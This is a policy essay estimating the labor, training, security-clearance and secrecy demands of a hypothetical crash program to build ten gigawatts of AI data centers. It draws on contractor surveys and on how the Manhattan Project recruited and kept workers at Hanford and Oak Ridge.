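Many apprentices never finish. AIR's *Inside Wireman Apprentice Retention Study* (2024) found that 32 percent of apprentices in the program for commercial and industrial electricians drop out. The dropout rate is higher across construction as a whole. *Factors associated with construction apprenticeship completion in the United States* followed 335,212 apprentices from 2012 to 2023. By the end, 40.1 percent had cancelled, 24.8 percent had completed and 35 percent were still enrolled. Of those no longer enrolled, only 38 percent had completed.

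CSIS wants apprenticeship programs to grow by at least 50 percent by 2030, moderately faster than they have grown recently. ABC's figures show that nonunion programs, which have 31 percent of apprentices, grew by 60 percent between 2020 and 2025, while union programs grew by 21 percent. Total growth was therefore about 31 percent.

CSIS considers the shortage of instructors the most acute limit. Electricians with data center experience may earn $80,000 to $120,000 in the field, while teaching jobs often pay $50,000 to $70,000. A training center with high-voltage and liquid-cooling equipment often costs $5 million to $10 million. A crash program could easily afford to raise teaching pay and build the centers. Paying 10,000 instructors an extra $70,000 each would cost $700 million a year, about 0.1 percent of the $550 billion that the ten-gigawatt example would cost. But each instructor hired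 would mean one fewer journeyman installing cable, unless the program can bring back recent retirees, as CSIS suggests.

Supervised training places are harder to add with money. An apprentice needs a contractor with work to do and a journeyman to work beside, and states commonly limit the number of apprentices per journeyman. Nonunion firms may have some spare training capacity. IEC points out that 68 percent of construction apprentices are in union programs, although only 11 percent of construction workers belonged to unions in 2025, and takes this as evidence that nonunion firms have room to train more. But those firms may equally have chosen to train informally or to hire people whom others have trained.

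The GAO, the audit agency of Congress, has noted that low starting wages also put off recruits. Ironworker apprentices usually start at about half of a journeyman's pay, though people who completed registered apprenticeships averaged about $80,000 in their first year afterward. A government stipend could close the gap with journeyman pay and would probably attract more apprentices, but they would not finish training in time. Someone who begins a four-year apprenticeship in January 2027 finishes at the start of 2031, two years after the ten-gigawatt example is supposed to be running.

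### Is there a shortage?

In the 2026 yearly labor survey by the Associated General Contractors of America (AGC), 81 percent of firms with openings for electricians had difficulty filling them, the highest share for any craft. AGC ran the survey with the training body NCCER in July and August, and its *2026 Workforce Survey Analysis* (2026) draws on 1,830 responses. Worker shortages had delayed projects at 42 percent of firms. Long waits for electrical equipment, the next most common cause, had delayed projects at 29 percent.

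In the same survey, however, 37 percent of firms had cut their headcount by at least 5 percent, more than the 34 percent that had increased it by that much. Growth was concentrated among the largest contractors, 79 percent of which had added workers. Only 35 percent of firms had started or increased spending on training, a low share for an industry that calls the lack of qualified candidates its main hiring problem.

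Contractors also give roughly this answer every time. In AGC's outlook survey the previous winter, 82 percent had difficulty filling hourly craft jobs, according to Construction Dive, and AGC's economist told the Dallas Fed that the survey had 951 responses. Fortune (2026) cites 92 percent for 2025. The questions differ, so the figures don't form a trend, but a share that stays above 80 percent while a third of firms are shrinking is only a rough measure of scarcity. Some of these jobs may also be hard to fill only at the wage offered. AGC uses the results to argue for work visas and training money.

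The data center figures need similar care. AGC reports that 58 percent said data center projects had increased competition for skilled workers, 49 percent reported wage pressure and 30 percent reported more turnover. In one place AGC describes these as percentages of firms reporting on the effects, and in another as percentages of contractors doing data center work. Those contractors were only 28 percent of respondents, so if the percentages refer to them, 58 percent of them is about 16 percent of everyone surveyed.

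Accounts from the sites suggest that experienced workers are harder to find than recruits. *Data center build-out creates new stress test for Georgia construction firms* (Hansen 2026) quotes Boyd Worsham, the head of NCCER, who finds the data center jobs overwhelming even after 45 years in construction. He said the industry puts young people who have never set foot on a building site on the country's biggest projects. In AGC's survey, 83 percent of firms lost at least some new field workers within 90 days, and 42 percent had trouble with recruits who failed to show up or soon quit.

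Contractors have responded with better offers, including benefits on and off the jobsite (Obando 2026, *‘It’s about taking care of people’*). The staffing firm Kelly Services suggests recruiting from telecommunications and utility grid work (Kalser 2026, *Data center employers face acute shortage of skilled workers, report finds*). Recruiting from telecommunications is sensible because the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects jobs for telecommunications installers to decline. Grid workers are a worse source because the bureau expects strong growth in demand for them, and an AI program would need them to connect its own power.

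The most quoted figure on the other side is OpenAI's estimate that its construction plans would need 20 percent of the skilled trades workforce. TechRepublic traces it to an analysis of those plans that OpenAI commissioned and sent to the White House science office in October 2025. In the accompanying letter, OpenAI asked for faster energy permits, a national reserve of raw materials and a national project to add 100 GW of generation a year. These requests gave it a reason to present its plans as a national undertaking, but it also has reason to know its own plans, so the figure is worth checking.

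The four trades in the table add up to about 1.54 million workers, and 20 percent of them is about 308,000. If OpenAI meant 308,000 people employed throughout the five years, they could build about 140 GW of data centers with their own power plants, based on CSIS's coefficients. If it meant 308,000 person-years in total, they could build 28 GW. Both figures are at least four times the size of Stargate at the time, and including the carpenters and mechanics OpenAI also listed would raise them. TechRepublic summarized the need as "tens of thousands" of new tradespeople, which conflicts with the first reading but fits the second, an average of about 62,000 people at a time. The 20 percent is still weak evidence of scarcity, because nobody outside the company can tell how it was calculated.

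Wages are a better test of a shortage. When employers can't find enough of some kind of worker, they bid against each other, and pay for that work rises faster than pay in other occupations. The bureau's median pay for electricians rose 1.3 percent, from $62,350 in May 2024 to $63,190 in May 2025. The median rose 3 percent for all occupations and 2.9 percent for construction trades. By these figures, electricians' pay fell relative to other workers' pay during a data center boom.

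These wage figures are limited evidence. The survey behind them pools three years of employer reports, which smooths out sudden changes, and it excludes overtime and lodging payments, which are much of what a traveling electrician gains from a data center job. Hiring many apprentices also lowers a trade's median wage. The largest jump in spending came later. Fortune puts the combined 2026 capital spending of five big technology companies at $700 billion, up from $400 billion the year before. In AGC's survey, 55 percent of firms had raised craft pay by more than they did a year earlier.

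Work elsewhere in construction has also slackened. Sherwood reported that data centers made up only 2.3 percent of American construction spending, while private nonresidential construction as a whole had fallen for seven months in a row and was nearly 8 percent below its December 2023 peak. In AGC's survey, 55 percent of firms said a project other than a data center had been cancelled, postponed or scaled back in the previous six months. A crash program would draw some of its electricians from projects like these and others from homebuilding.

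Economists usually respond to claims of a labor shortage by saying that higher pay would attract workers. I think this is mostly right for a single 10 GW program. The site-based estimate was 108,500 person-years of labor. At $63 an hour, which Bontigui and colleagues gave as the rate for a field electrician including overtime and premiums, the whole workforce would cost about $14 billion. Doubling everyone's pay would add another $14 billion, or roughly 2.5 percent of the program's cost, and hardly any other builder could match that pay.

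Higher pay moves journeymen from one site to another and buys longer hours within weeks, and within months it may draw some people out of retirement. But training a new journeyman takes four or five years. A well-funded program that needs 3 or 4 percent of electricians can therefore hire them away from other projects, leaving those projects short of workers. A program that needs 30 or 40 percent can't do this, because it would have to take electricians who keep factories, hospitals and the grid running.

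### How wartime industry made skilled workers

American employers also complained of a shortage of craftsmen in 1940, as munitions orders rose. That summer the federal government began paying public vocational schools to run short courses instead of waiting for apprenticeships. Some courses were for unemployed people and others for workers who wanted to advance, and the schools recorded more than seven million enrollments by 1945. Beginners usually spent a few weeks or months learning one kind of work, such as welding or running a machine tool.

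A second effort trained foremen to teach. The Training Within Industry service, a federal agency staffed largely by managers on loan from companies, ran the courses. The best known, Job Instruction, took ten hours in five sessions. A foreman learned to break a job into steps, show them to a learner, watch the learner try them, and come back later to check. According to its 1945 final report, the service issued about 1.75 million certificates in some 16,500 plants, more than half of them for Job Instruction.

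Lens grinding was one of the service's first assignments. The armed forces needed grinders for optical instruments, and the trade believed that a grinder took five years to train. The service's staff divided the work into about 20 tasks, kept the few most exacting for experienced grinders, and had beginners doing the rest within months. Splitting a skilled job into simple tasks so that briefly trained workers can do most of it is called dilution. Employers combined it with upgrading, which meant moving each worker to a harder task once he or she had learned the present one, and hiring newcomers for the simplest tasks.

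Dilution went furthest in the shipyards, where employment rose from under 200,000 in 1940 to about 1.7 million in late 1943. Most of the new workers had never seen a ship built. To build more than 2,700 Liberty ships, a standard cargo vessel, yards replaced most riveting with welding and assembled large sections on the ground. Welding down onto a flat seam is much easier than welding a vertical or overhead one, so yards turned the sections to make most seams flat. People with a few weeks of training in flat welding could then do those seams, while better welders did the rest. Labor hours per ship roughly halved as the program went on, although new equipment and better layouts account for part of the drop.

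The quality was uneven. A government board reported in 1946 that about 970 of some 4,700 welded merchant ships had fractured and eight had been lost. It held novice welders only partly responsible. Cracks could start at defective welds, but the steel also turned brittle in cold water, and square hatch corners concentrated the stress. The program's defenders can fairly argue that a cargo ship that might crack was still worth having in 1943.

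Injuries also rose. Official counts for manufacturing went from about 15 disabling injuries per million hours worked in 1940 to about 20 in 1943. Inexperience was one cause, but people were also working longer hours on older machines, and nobody has cleanly separated the effects. A reasonable guess is that a crash program would risk a similar increase of about a third, on sites where union electricians already describe 60-hour weeks as common.

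Two conditions made all this easier than it would be now. About one American worker in seven was unemployed in 1940, whereas construction unemployment was between 3.2 and 4.2 percent in the peak months of 2024, according to tEDmag. The yards also built one design repeatedly, while data centers are less uniform and their power and cooling systems change with each generation of chips.

### Dilution on a data center

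If the government fixed a design early and did not change it, a ten-gigawatt program would contain dozens of nearly identical halls, each with the same cable trays, switchgear and pipe runs.

Briefly trained workers could do much of the electrical work in a new hall. They can mount trays, bend and run conduit, pull and label cable, and set equipment in place. Nearly all of this happens before anyone turns on the power, and apprentices and helpers do a lot of it today. If each journeyman worked with one newcomer of equal output, the example would need 12,500 to 16,500 journeymen at its peak instead of 25,000 to 33,000. With three such newcomers per journeyman, it would need 6,250 to 8,250. Newcomers would be slower at first, so it would initially need about half as many again, or roughly 9,400 to 12,400.

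On paper, a quarter of the range is 6,000 to 8,000 people, and one and a half times that is 9,000 to 12,000. Going from one newcomer per journeyman to three gains less than it appears to, because a journeyman watching three beginners installs very little himself.

Licensing limits the supply of skilled workers less than people tend to assume. CSIS notes that only fully trained journeymen work on live circuits, but most of the wiring in a new building isn't live while crews install it. State rules on supervision would matter more. A federal program on federal land might escape some of them, since the Supreme Court ruled in 1956 that Arkansas couldn't demand a state license from a contractor building on an Air Force base. The private developers who now lease federal land probably have a weaker claim to that exemption.

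The physical limits on using beginners are firmer. A badly made joint in a high-voltage cable can look sound and then overheat or explode under load, and line workers, who handle live high-voltage equipment, take three or four years to reach journeyman level. Commissioning suits beginners even less, because technicians need broad training to work out why a system isn't working properly. Crews diluted with narrowly trained beginners would also make commissioning take longer, because their mistakes in the panels would surface then and take up the time of the technicians, who are the scarcest workers on the site.

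Pipe welding is the closest match to the shipyards. A pipefitter joining a chilled-water main in a finished hall has to weld all the way around a fixed pipe, including underneath. In a factory, a machine turns the pipe so the welder can stay in the easy position, and crews then need to weld only the last few joints on site.

Factories can also wire switchgear, batteries and cooling pumps into prefabricated modules, which arrive by truck ready to connect. Factory work needs less training than site work and pays less. Assemblers and fabricators had a median wage of $39,720 in 2023, compared with $52,000 for construction trades, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Bontigui and colleagues expect modules to save 7,500 field hours per megawatt, or 37,500 person-years on 10 GW. Even if all of those hours moved to factories, people with weeks of training could do most of the work, provided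 the factories exist.

The Abilene data center, where most of the electrical infrastructure was prefabricated, suggests how much labor prefabrication can save. Its electrical workforce peaked at 1,800 for 1.2 GW. At that ratio, a 10 GW program would need about 15,000 electrical workers at its peak, roughly half the earlier estimate. That may be too low, because Abilene's builders could stagger work on their eight buildings and a two-year program mostly couldn't.

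Multiplying this saving by the saving from dilution would overstate the total, because most of the simple, repeated tasks that a newcomer could learn in weeks are ones that modules move into a factory. A heavily prefabricated program would need fewer electricians, but most of those 15,000 would have to be journeymen, because the work left on site is connecting, testing and repairing.

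## Who may work on a secret site

A government that treated the program as a matter of national security might want skilled electricians who are also citizens or have passed a background check, and each condition would rule some of them out. The number excluded would depend on how much of the site the government wants to protect, and proposals differ on this. Harris and Harris (2025), in *America's Superintelligence Project*, a study from the firm Gladstone AI, call for a new data center with security built in from the start. Others would protect only a small part of the site.

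### The rules for secure rooms

AI data centers have no common security standard. Harris and Harris found that builders mostly follow whatever their customers write into the contract. The closest government model is the SCIF (sensitive compartmented information facility), a room or building where officials handle the most closely held intelligence. A directive, ICD 705, governs these facilities, and the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021) gives the detailed building rules.

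Ordinary construction workers don't need a clearance to build a SCIF in the United States. American companies should do the work with American citizens, but they may also use other "U.S. persons", meaning permanent residents and certain refugees and people with asylum. If non-citizens work on the job, the official who will approve the facility must arrange extra safeguards. Abroad, builders who don't use cleared contractors must have construction surveillance technicians, who hold Top Secret clearances and watch the crews. The standard *ICS 705-1* doesn't require these technicians at sites in the United States, although the approving official can still ask for them.

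Every project needs a construction security plan before the contract is awarded. According to the Society of American Military Engineers, or SAME (2026), the plan includes how to handle drawings, how to buy, ship and store materials, and how to control workers. Guards at the gate may check identities, search people at random, inspect vehicles and turn away cameras. A site security manager inspects the work and has three business days to report any departure from the plan.

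Materials could be more trouble than people. SAME's *Creating SCIFs That Secure and Inspire* describes inspectors checking or pre-approving every item, "from bags of screws to entire air handlers", before it goes into locked storage. The center's detailed rules on buying, transporting and storing materials are in its chapters on facilities abroad, so a domestic program might avoid the full set. A program that adopted them all would have to inspect nearly everything that goes into dozens of halls. Prefabrication would not avoid these inspections, because the center applies its security standards wherever the fabrication happens. The factories meant to save field labor would need their own guards and inspectors.

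The cost of restricting who may work on the site is hard to estimate. Adamo Security's *Five tips for creating an effective and clear CSP*, advice from a firm in this business, warns that requiring citizens when U.S. persons would be enough shrinks the pool of contractors, raises the price and can delay the job. A crash program could absorb the higher price, since labor is a small part of its cost, but the delay would matter more. The rules may also have changed, since Edwards (2025), in *ICD 705 Construction Security Requirements*, expected their first major revision in 15 years.

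### Waiting for a clearance

A clearance is the government's decision that someone may see classified information. For employees of defense contractors, the closest match to construction crews, ClearanceJobs gives the current average wait as 243 days for Top Secret, a third of a two-year schedule, and 197 for Secret. Jones, in *DCSA Processing Times*, cites lower government-wide averages of 205 days for Top Secret and 92 for Secret in the first quarter of fiscal 2026, and notes that officials first published the Secret figure as 104 and later changed it without comment.

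Hiring more investigators would address less than half of the delay, because the investigation accounts for only 97 of the 243 days a Top Secret clearance takes. Adjudication, in which officials judge the completed file, accounts for 126. The government's most encouraging figures, in the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026), show investigations for the highest-risk jobs falling from 157 days to 60, but they exclude adjudication and the slowest tenth of cases. GAO found that the average time for a first Top Secret clearance kept rising from fiscal 2022 to 2025.

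A large construction program would also lengthen the backlog of investigations, which rose from 98,000 in January 2026 to more than 152,000 by the third fiscal quarter. The ten-gigawatt example needs about 100,000 workers at its peak, and clearing them would add about two-thirds to the backlog, not counting replacements for workers who quit.

The council estimates that about 80 percent of new workers start on a preliminary decision, based on their forms, fingerprints and a few quick record checks, while the full investigation continues. The estimate is rough because only about half of agencies supplied data. A crash program would surely let people start this way too. It could also hire tradespeople who already hold clearances, since transferring a clearance between employers within the Pentagon's system takes about two days. However, most of these tradespeople presumably have work on other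 secret projects.

### How the Manhattan Project screened its builders

The Manhattan Project could keep checks on construction workers light because it told them very little. According to the Nuclear Museum, every employee wore a badge with a photograph, a job title and a clearance level. Construction workers usually had low clearance and learned only what their task required, while the leading scientists wore white badges and generally knew the project's purpose. Tschirhart and Stockton (2025), in *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, write that the FBI rigorously checked the background of everyone employed at the project's peak. That is probably too strong for laborers, whom the Army checked mainly with questionnaires and fingerprints.

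Hiding a site's purpose from its workers would be harder at a data center. A pipefitter at Oak Ridge could weld for a year without guessing what the plant made, but anyone who works in a hall full of server racks knows what it is for. A program could still restrict access to the drawings, the network layout and the details of the control systems.

Secrecy also interfered with labor law. The National Labor Relations Act let workers petition for a union election, but the process involved public hearings that might have revealed what the plants did. The Manhattan District's history of its personnel work describes how officials got the labor board to suspend petitions or persuaded unions to withdraw them. At Oak Ridge, workers filed the first petition in the fall of 1943, but plant workers did not vote until August 1946, a year after the war. District officials attended union meetings there and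 reviewed the unions' mail. Hanford's plant operators still had no recognized union at the end of 1946.

Most construction workers were less affected, because their contractors already had agreements with the building trades unions. Recruiting was probably a bigger problem for the building program. The district had to compete for workers across the country with war programs that could advertise what they were making, and its history lists security restrictions among the conditions that made it harder to keep workers.

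Information did get out. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* takes its count from the official history's volume on security. The count is of investigations into suspected disclosures, not all of which were serious losses. Counterintelligence agents worked undercover as electricians, painters and contractors, but the Federation notes that Soviet agents still penetrated the project. The physicist Klaus Fuchs passed on detailed information about the plutonium bomb. As far as anyone knows, Germany and Japan learned little of use. The American public did not learn the purpose of the sites until August 1945, although tens of thousands of people lived beside them.

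The most damaging spies had access to the design work at Los Alamos, and nobody has traced a comparable loss to the crews who poured concrete. But skilled tradespeople can also be a security risk. One of the spies, David Greenglass, was an Army machinist who made parts for the bomb's explosive lenses.

### Immigrant workers and foreign specialists

About a quarter of American construction workers were born abroad. The share is much higher in drywall, roofing and general labor than in licensed trades such as electrical work. Many of these workers are citizens or permanent residents, but perhaps one construction worker in eight has no legal status. If that share held for the ten-gigawatt example, a rule limiting the site to U.S. persons would exclude more than 12,000 of the 100,000 workers needed at its peak. A citizens-only rule would exclude more. Either rule would most reduce the crews for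 early work and the finishing trades, although the site holds little secret information while laborers are grading the land.

Immigration enforcement has already disrupted construction sites. In May 2025 agents arrested more than 100 people at one building site in Tallahassee, Florida. In AGC's workforce survey that summer, 28 percent of contractors said enforcement had affected them directly or indirectly in the previous six months, though only about 5 percent reported a visit by agents. The rest were affected because workers stayed away or subcontractors lost people. Builders in the Rio Grande Valley of Texas had similar complaints over the winter of 2025–26. Large data center contractors probably check papers more carefully than homebuilders do, but they hire many of the same subcontractors for concrete and earthwork.

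On September 4, 2025, agents raided the battery plant that Hyundai and LG Energy Solution were building near Savannah, Georgia. They detained 475 people, more than 300 of them South Korean. Many of the Koreans were specialists who had come for a few months on short-term business visas or visa waivers to install and test the production lines. American authorities said the visas and waivers did not permit this work, which the Korean side disputed in many cases. Most of the Koreans flew home a week later. Hyundai expected the plant to open at least two or three months late. The two governments later agreed that Korean companies could use business visas to send people to install and service equipment.

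TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, had the same need in Arizona. In 2023 it postponed production at its first factory there from 2024 to 2025, blaming a shortage of workers who could install its specialized equipment. It arranged to bring experienced technicians from Taiwan, and local building unions objected that Americans could do the work. Arizona had plenty of good pipefitters, but very few people in the United States had equipped a factory like this, and the quickest way to learn was to work beside someone who had. The makers of large transformers and gas turbines, several of them foreign, also often send their own engineers to start up the equipment.

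This complicates the strictest security plans. Harris and Harris want the United States to make as many of its own transformers, power supplies, cables and cooling parts as possible, because a hostile supplier could tamper with them. But to set up the factories quickly, the country would need foreign specialists, whom a strict citizenship rule would keep out. A program could admit them to the factories and bar them from the data centers, but foreigners would still have set up the machines that make the parts.

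### Could a gigawatt site be hidden?

Few people who track data centers think a gigawatt site could be built in secret. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* gives two reasons. Such a site takes thousands of construction workers from many organizations, which makes it hard to vet them all. It also needs rows of large chillers or cooling towers outdoors, where satellites can see them. Epoch AI therefore considers the comparison with the Manhattan Project "somewhat inapt".

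When Epoch AI launched its public database in November 2025, it was tracking 13 large American sites through satellite images and permit records (*Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, 2025). Its researchers measure a site's cooling equipment to estimate how much power the site can draw. Anyone can buy the satellite images, and foreign intelligence services have better ones. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* gives prices from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, so images of the 3.5 square kilometers at Abilene might cost as little as $50.

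A government could try to hide the program by splitting it into small sites. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, studied how small a site must be to escape notice. Their software for finding data centers in satellite images detected every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed four below that size. The evidence is thin, since it comes from one study that used public data. But at 10 MW a site, the ten-gigawatt example would need 1,000 sites, and crews could no longer move from one building to the next. Koopmanschap and Barten also think that a determined state might conceal a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. The upper end is less than 1 percent of the 18 million in the example.

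The chip purchases would reveal the program even if the buildings didn't. Koopmanschap and Barten put the world's stock of frontier AI chips at 20.2 million and estimated that only about a million of them had untraceable owners. Nvidia could not sell almost as many again to one customer without investors and suppliers noticing. Building underground wouldn't help much, because the site would still have to release its heat and the power plants would be in the open. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, add that governments already have ways to detect underground construction.

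It is much easier to hide what happens inside a site than to hide the site itself. Satellite images can't show which chips are in a building, and according to Scher and Thiergart they are unlikely to distinguish an AI data center from any other kind. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports Epoch AI's warning that even a perfect analysis of a site may not reveal who uses it. Private companies already use non-disclosure agreements to keep such details secret. *How NDAs keep AI data center details hidden from Americans* (2025) reports that five elected officials in different counties said these agreements barred them from sharing information about data center projects with their constituents. Similarly, the Manhattan Project protected the purpose of its plants and the design of the bomb, though the plants themselves were enormous and plainly visible.

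### Clearing only the last crews

The most valuable thing inside an AI data center is the model weights, the numbers a model has learned in training. Anyone who copies them has in effect stolen the model. The weights don't arrive until the building is nearly finished, which is the main argument for requiring security clearances only for people who join late in the project. Sella Nevo, lead author of a RAND report on protecting weights, told Tschirhart and Stockton that the highest level of security would affect only small groups who work directly on the most advanced models. He was talking about laboratory staff, but by the same reasoning most construction workers would never need a clearance.

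Harris and Harris reply that "security can't be bolted on later". They worry about hidden devices in equipment, especially in the small controllers that sit on server boards and keep running when the server is off. One Taiwanese company makes about 70 percent of these controllers. They also took former special forces operators to a working data center, and one thought someone could destroy a key component for under $20,000. The site's security lead guessed repairs would take at least six months.

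These are serious weaknesses, but requiring security clearances for construction workers would fix few of them. A controller with a hidden flaw is as dangerous when a cleared electrician installs it, and an outside attacker doesn't need a job on the site. Better parts inspection and stronger physical protection would do more to address these weaknesses. The main risk from workers is that one of them hides a device, copies the drawings or learns where the building is weakest. Most opportunities to do so come once crews start installing cable and control panels, though some come earlier, when they bury the main cable routes.

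A sensible program would therefore check identities at the gate from the first day, have inspectors watch the buried cable work, and require clearances for the crews who fit out and test the halls. The electricians alone would number 25,000 to 33,000 at the peak, or about 15,000 with heavy prefabrication. Clearing them would add 10 to 22 percent to the present backlog of investigations. Fit-out in a two-year program might begin around the twelfth month. Since a Top Secret clearance takes about eight months, the electricians would have to apply by the fourth month, when most of them would still be working for other employers.

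In 1950 the contractor Holmes & Narver was building a nuclear test base in the Pacific and needed laborers quickly. Security officers went with its recruiters to Dallas and approved new men after a quick local check. This filled the jobs, but the government required a full clearance for anyone who would stay past January 15, 1951. In the fall of 1950, about 430 men already on the site had to fill out new questionnaires, because otherwise the contractor would have had too few cleared workers to finish the job.

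## Recruiting, directing and keeping the workers

A crash program has to hire far more people than it employs at any one time, because many leave long before the job ends. The best record of how many more comes from the Hanford plant, which the chemical company du Pont, the Army's main contractor, built between March 1943 and March 1945 in dry, thinly settled country.

### Hiring for Hanford

Shipyards and aircraft factories had already hired most of the Northwest's available workers. Within two weeks of the start of work, officials from the Army, du Pont and the War Manpower Commission, the federal agency that controlled wartime hiring, agreed that nearly all the workers would have to come from other regions.

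Du Pont's paid recruiters traveled from town to town on routes that the commission picked to minimize harm to local war industries. The commission advertised each visit, and the recruiter worked from the local office of the United States Employment Service, the government's network of job centers. Recruits who couldn't afford the train got a coach ticket, and du Pont deducted the cost from their pay. The campaign peaked in July 1944, with 153 recruiters on the road.

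Recruiters for Hanford interviewed 262,040 people in 746 cities and hired 94,307, according to the Manhattan District's construction history of the site. Getting each recruit to the site and onto the payroll cost about $52, less than a week's pay for a Hanford laborer. The campaign therefore cost about $5 million, or 1.4 percent of the $343 million spent on construction.

The workforce peaked at 45,090 on June 21, 1944, so the contractors interviewed nearly six people and hired about 2.1 for every job at the peak. Construction took 126 million hours, an average of 1,340 per recruit, or 25 weeks at the site's usual 54 hours a week.

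The true number of hires was probably higher. The District recorded 14,701 cases of men seeking draft deferments and estimated that these were about 10 percent of the men employed on construction. That implies about 147,000 men, or 3.3 for every job at the peak. This estimate is rough because some men may have had more than one case. People who applied in person at the site could account for much of the gap between it and the lower count.

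Some recruits never started work. Late in 1943 the Employment Service hired 1,414 carpenters and laborers for Hanford without a du Pont interview, and only 1,123 of them reached the payroll. Others gave up at Pasco, the nearest railroad town, where trains arrived in the middle of the night and nobody met them. The contractors then set up a welcoming committee for every train, with beds for late arrivals and a guide to the hiring offices. The District saw recruits' attitudes clearly improve.

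Laborers came faster than craftsmen, so in the summer of 1943 Hanford's recruiters slowed the intake of laborers and began looking for skilled workers as well. By September they were short of both. The project manager and the Army's engineer in charge took copies of secret letters from Admiral King and Under Secretary of War Robert Patterson on the need to staff Hanford to the commission's regional offices.

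Several recruiting schemes failed. For about two months interviewers rode trains in Canada to meet Americans coming home from war jobs there and in Alaska, with no tangible result. A plan for union officials to send craftsmen through Kansas City lasted about a month. A campaign among Spanish-speaking workers recruited only 54 people in three months. The contractors had planned to house these workers in a separate camp, which may have put people off.

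Travel money worked better. From November 1943, workers with fewer than two days of unexcused absence in any month got their train fare back, up to $100, after four months on the job, and their fare home after another three months. (The District's personnel history gives three months for the first payment.) Arrivals rose at once, and in the month from November 20 the contractors hired more than 9,000 people. The traveling recruiters found 88 percent of them.

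### Why people left

Hiring had to continue at that rate because workers left almost as fast as they were hired. According to the personnel history of the Manhattan District, about 20 percent of Hanford's construction workers left each month between April and June 1944. At Oak Ridge the rate was 17 percent a month between February and April. Three-quarters of those who left Hanford quit, and the contractors fired the rest, mostly for absenteeism.

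From August 1943 the projects ran exit interviews. An interviewer asked each departing worker why they were leaving, tried to persuade good workers to stay, and sent others to a different contractor on the same site. The interviews also gave managers a tally of the reasons for quitting.

| Reason given for quitting | Hanford, April–June 1944 | Oak Ridge, February–April 1944 |
|---|---|---|
| Worker's illness | 26% | 22% |
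| Moving elsewhere, including going home | 19% | 25% |
| Another job | 14% | 10% |
| Working conditions | 13% | 14% |
| Illness in the family | 13% | 8% |
| Living conditions | 7% | 12% |
| Military service | 6% | 6% |
| Wages | 2% | 3% |

These answers may not be fully reliable. A worker who left without a good reason could have trouble getting another job, so it was safer to cite illness or family than money. Wage controls also meant that few employers could offer much higher pay. But some of the illness was real, since the District blamed dust for a quarter of it at Hanford. Workers there called the dust "termination powder" because unusually many people quit in the two days after a storm.

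About half of the workers who left Hanford had been there four weeks or less, and departures peaked at almost the same time as hiring. Much of the turnover therefore happened in workers' first month, and the welcoming committee and a faster sign-up could reduce it cheaply.

Working hours strongly affected recruiting and turnover. In August 1943 du Pont cut the week to 48 hours against Groves's advice, and turnover rose sharply among steamfitters, electricians and other scarce trades. In September Groves ordered a 54-hour week, after which turnover fell and recruiting picked up. With time and a half after 40 hours, the longer week paid about 17 percent more, and many of these workers had left home to earn as much as they could. The District concluded that longer hours often did more to attract and keep workers than exit interviews or recruiting drives.

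An eight-week attendance contest between the trades began at Hanford on November 1, 1943, and absenteeism fell from 9.8 percent to 6.9 percent while it ran. By the autumn of 1944 the weekly rate was between 3.8 and 6.7 percent. The contest probably wasn't the only cause, because the fare refund, which also depended on attendance, started in the same month.

Managers couldn't tell workers what they were building, so they appealed to the war effort in general. They exhibited captured German and Japanese equipment and started a "Stay-on-the-Job" campaign. In the summer of 1944 workers each gave a day's pay to buy the Air Forces a bomber, which they named *Day's Pay*. Better camp facilities also seem to have helped, though the District admitted it couldn't measure the effect.

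### Controls on hiring

During World War II, the United States government controlled which employers could hire a worker and how much they could pay, but it never drafted civilians into war jobs. President Roosevelt asked Congress for a law to do so in January 1944, and Congress did not pass one.

Oak Ridge was the first to benefit from these controls. In the spring of 1943 it was so short of laborers that work was close to falling behind schedule. The commission arranged for job centers in six southern states to send applicants to Oak Ridge's interviewer before any other employer could make them an offer, though applicants could turn the job down. According to the District, this was the first time the government had given an employer priority for workers. By July 1944 the system covered the whole country, and the Manhattan District had the highest priority.

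A second control was the certificate of availability. Workers who left while their employer still needed them did not get one, and without it no other employer was supposed to hire them for sixty days. For a Hanford laborer, sixty days without work meant losing about $500. Hanford still lost a fifth of its workers a month, so either many of them got around the rule or they disliked the place enough to accept that loss. Turnover might have been even higher without the rule.

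The commission could also issue a certificate that freed a worker to move to a more urgent job against the employer's wishes. From October 1943 it could do this for the Manhattan District even when the other employer was also doing urgent war work. Late in 1944 Los Alamos needed 190 machinists and toolmakers. Teams of an Army officer, a recruiter and a security agent went to six regions and recruited all 190 within a month, and the workers' employers had to let them go.

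In June 1944 Hanford and Oak Ridge together needed 2,500 more electricians than ordinary recruiting could find. Patterson, Groves and Edward Brown, the president of the electricians' union, agreed that other contractors would lend electricians for ninety days and hold their jobs and seniority for them. The government paid their fares both ways and $2.50 a day while they traveled. Officials called this the Brown-Patterson plan, and it filled the gap in two months, though Hanford's share was only 233 electricians and 89 line workers. The plan is the closest precedent for recruiting electricians, the hardest trade to staff in the example, but the example needs at least ten times as many as the plan supplied.

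Hanford also got workers from the Army. In August 1944 the secretary of war ordered the release of 200 plumbers and pipefitters who were not fit to serve overseas. The 198 who came worked as civilians at civilian pay, and the union accepted them whether or not they were members. The District thought their presence helped as much as their work, because the Army's willingness to give up soldiers convinced the other workers that the job mattered.

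Contractors could not freely outbid one another for workers. From October 1942 federal boards had to approve raises, and they generally refused anything more than 15 percent above the rates of January 1941. Oak Ridge's electricians got a raise beyond that limit, from $1.50 to $1.62½ an hour, only after the Army, the Navy and the commission had certified the need. The controls protected the project from richer rivals but also prevented it from raising wages to end a shortage, which is partly why overtime and train fares mattered so much.

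The draft was a constant threat to the workforce. Du Pont's recruiters concentrated on men the Army was unlikely to take. In March 1944, 51 percent of du Pont's men at Hanford were 38 or older, and three-quarters of those aged 18 to 26 had been found unfit for service. The law did not permit blanket deferments, so du Pont had to argue each case before a local draft board, and it won about 60 percent of them. Deferments also helped keep workers, since a man deferred because of his job risked being drafted if he quit.

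### Strikes and the bargain with the unions

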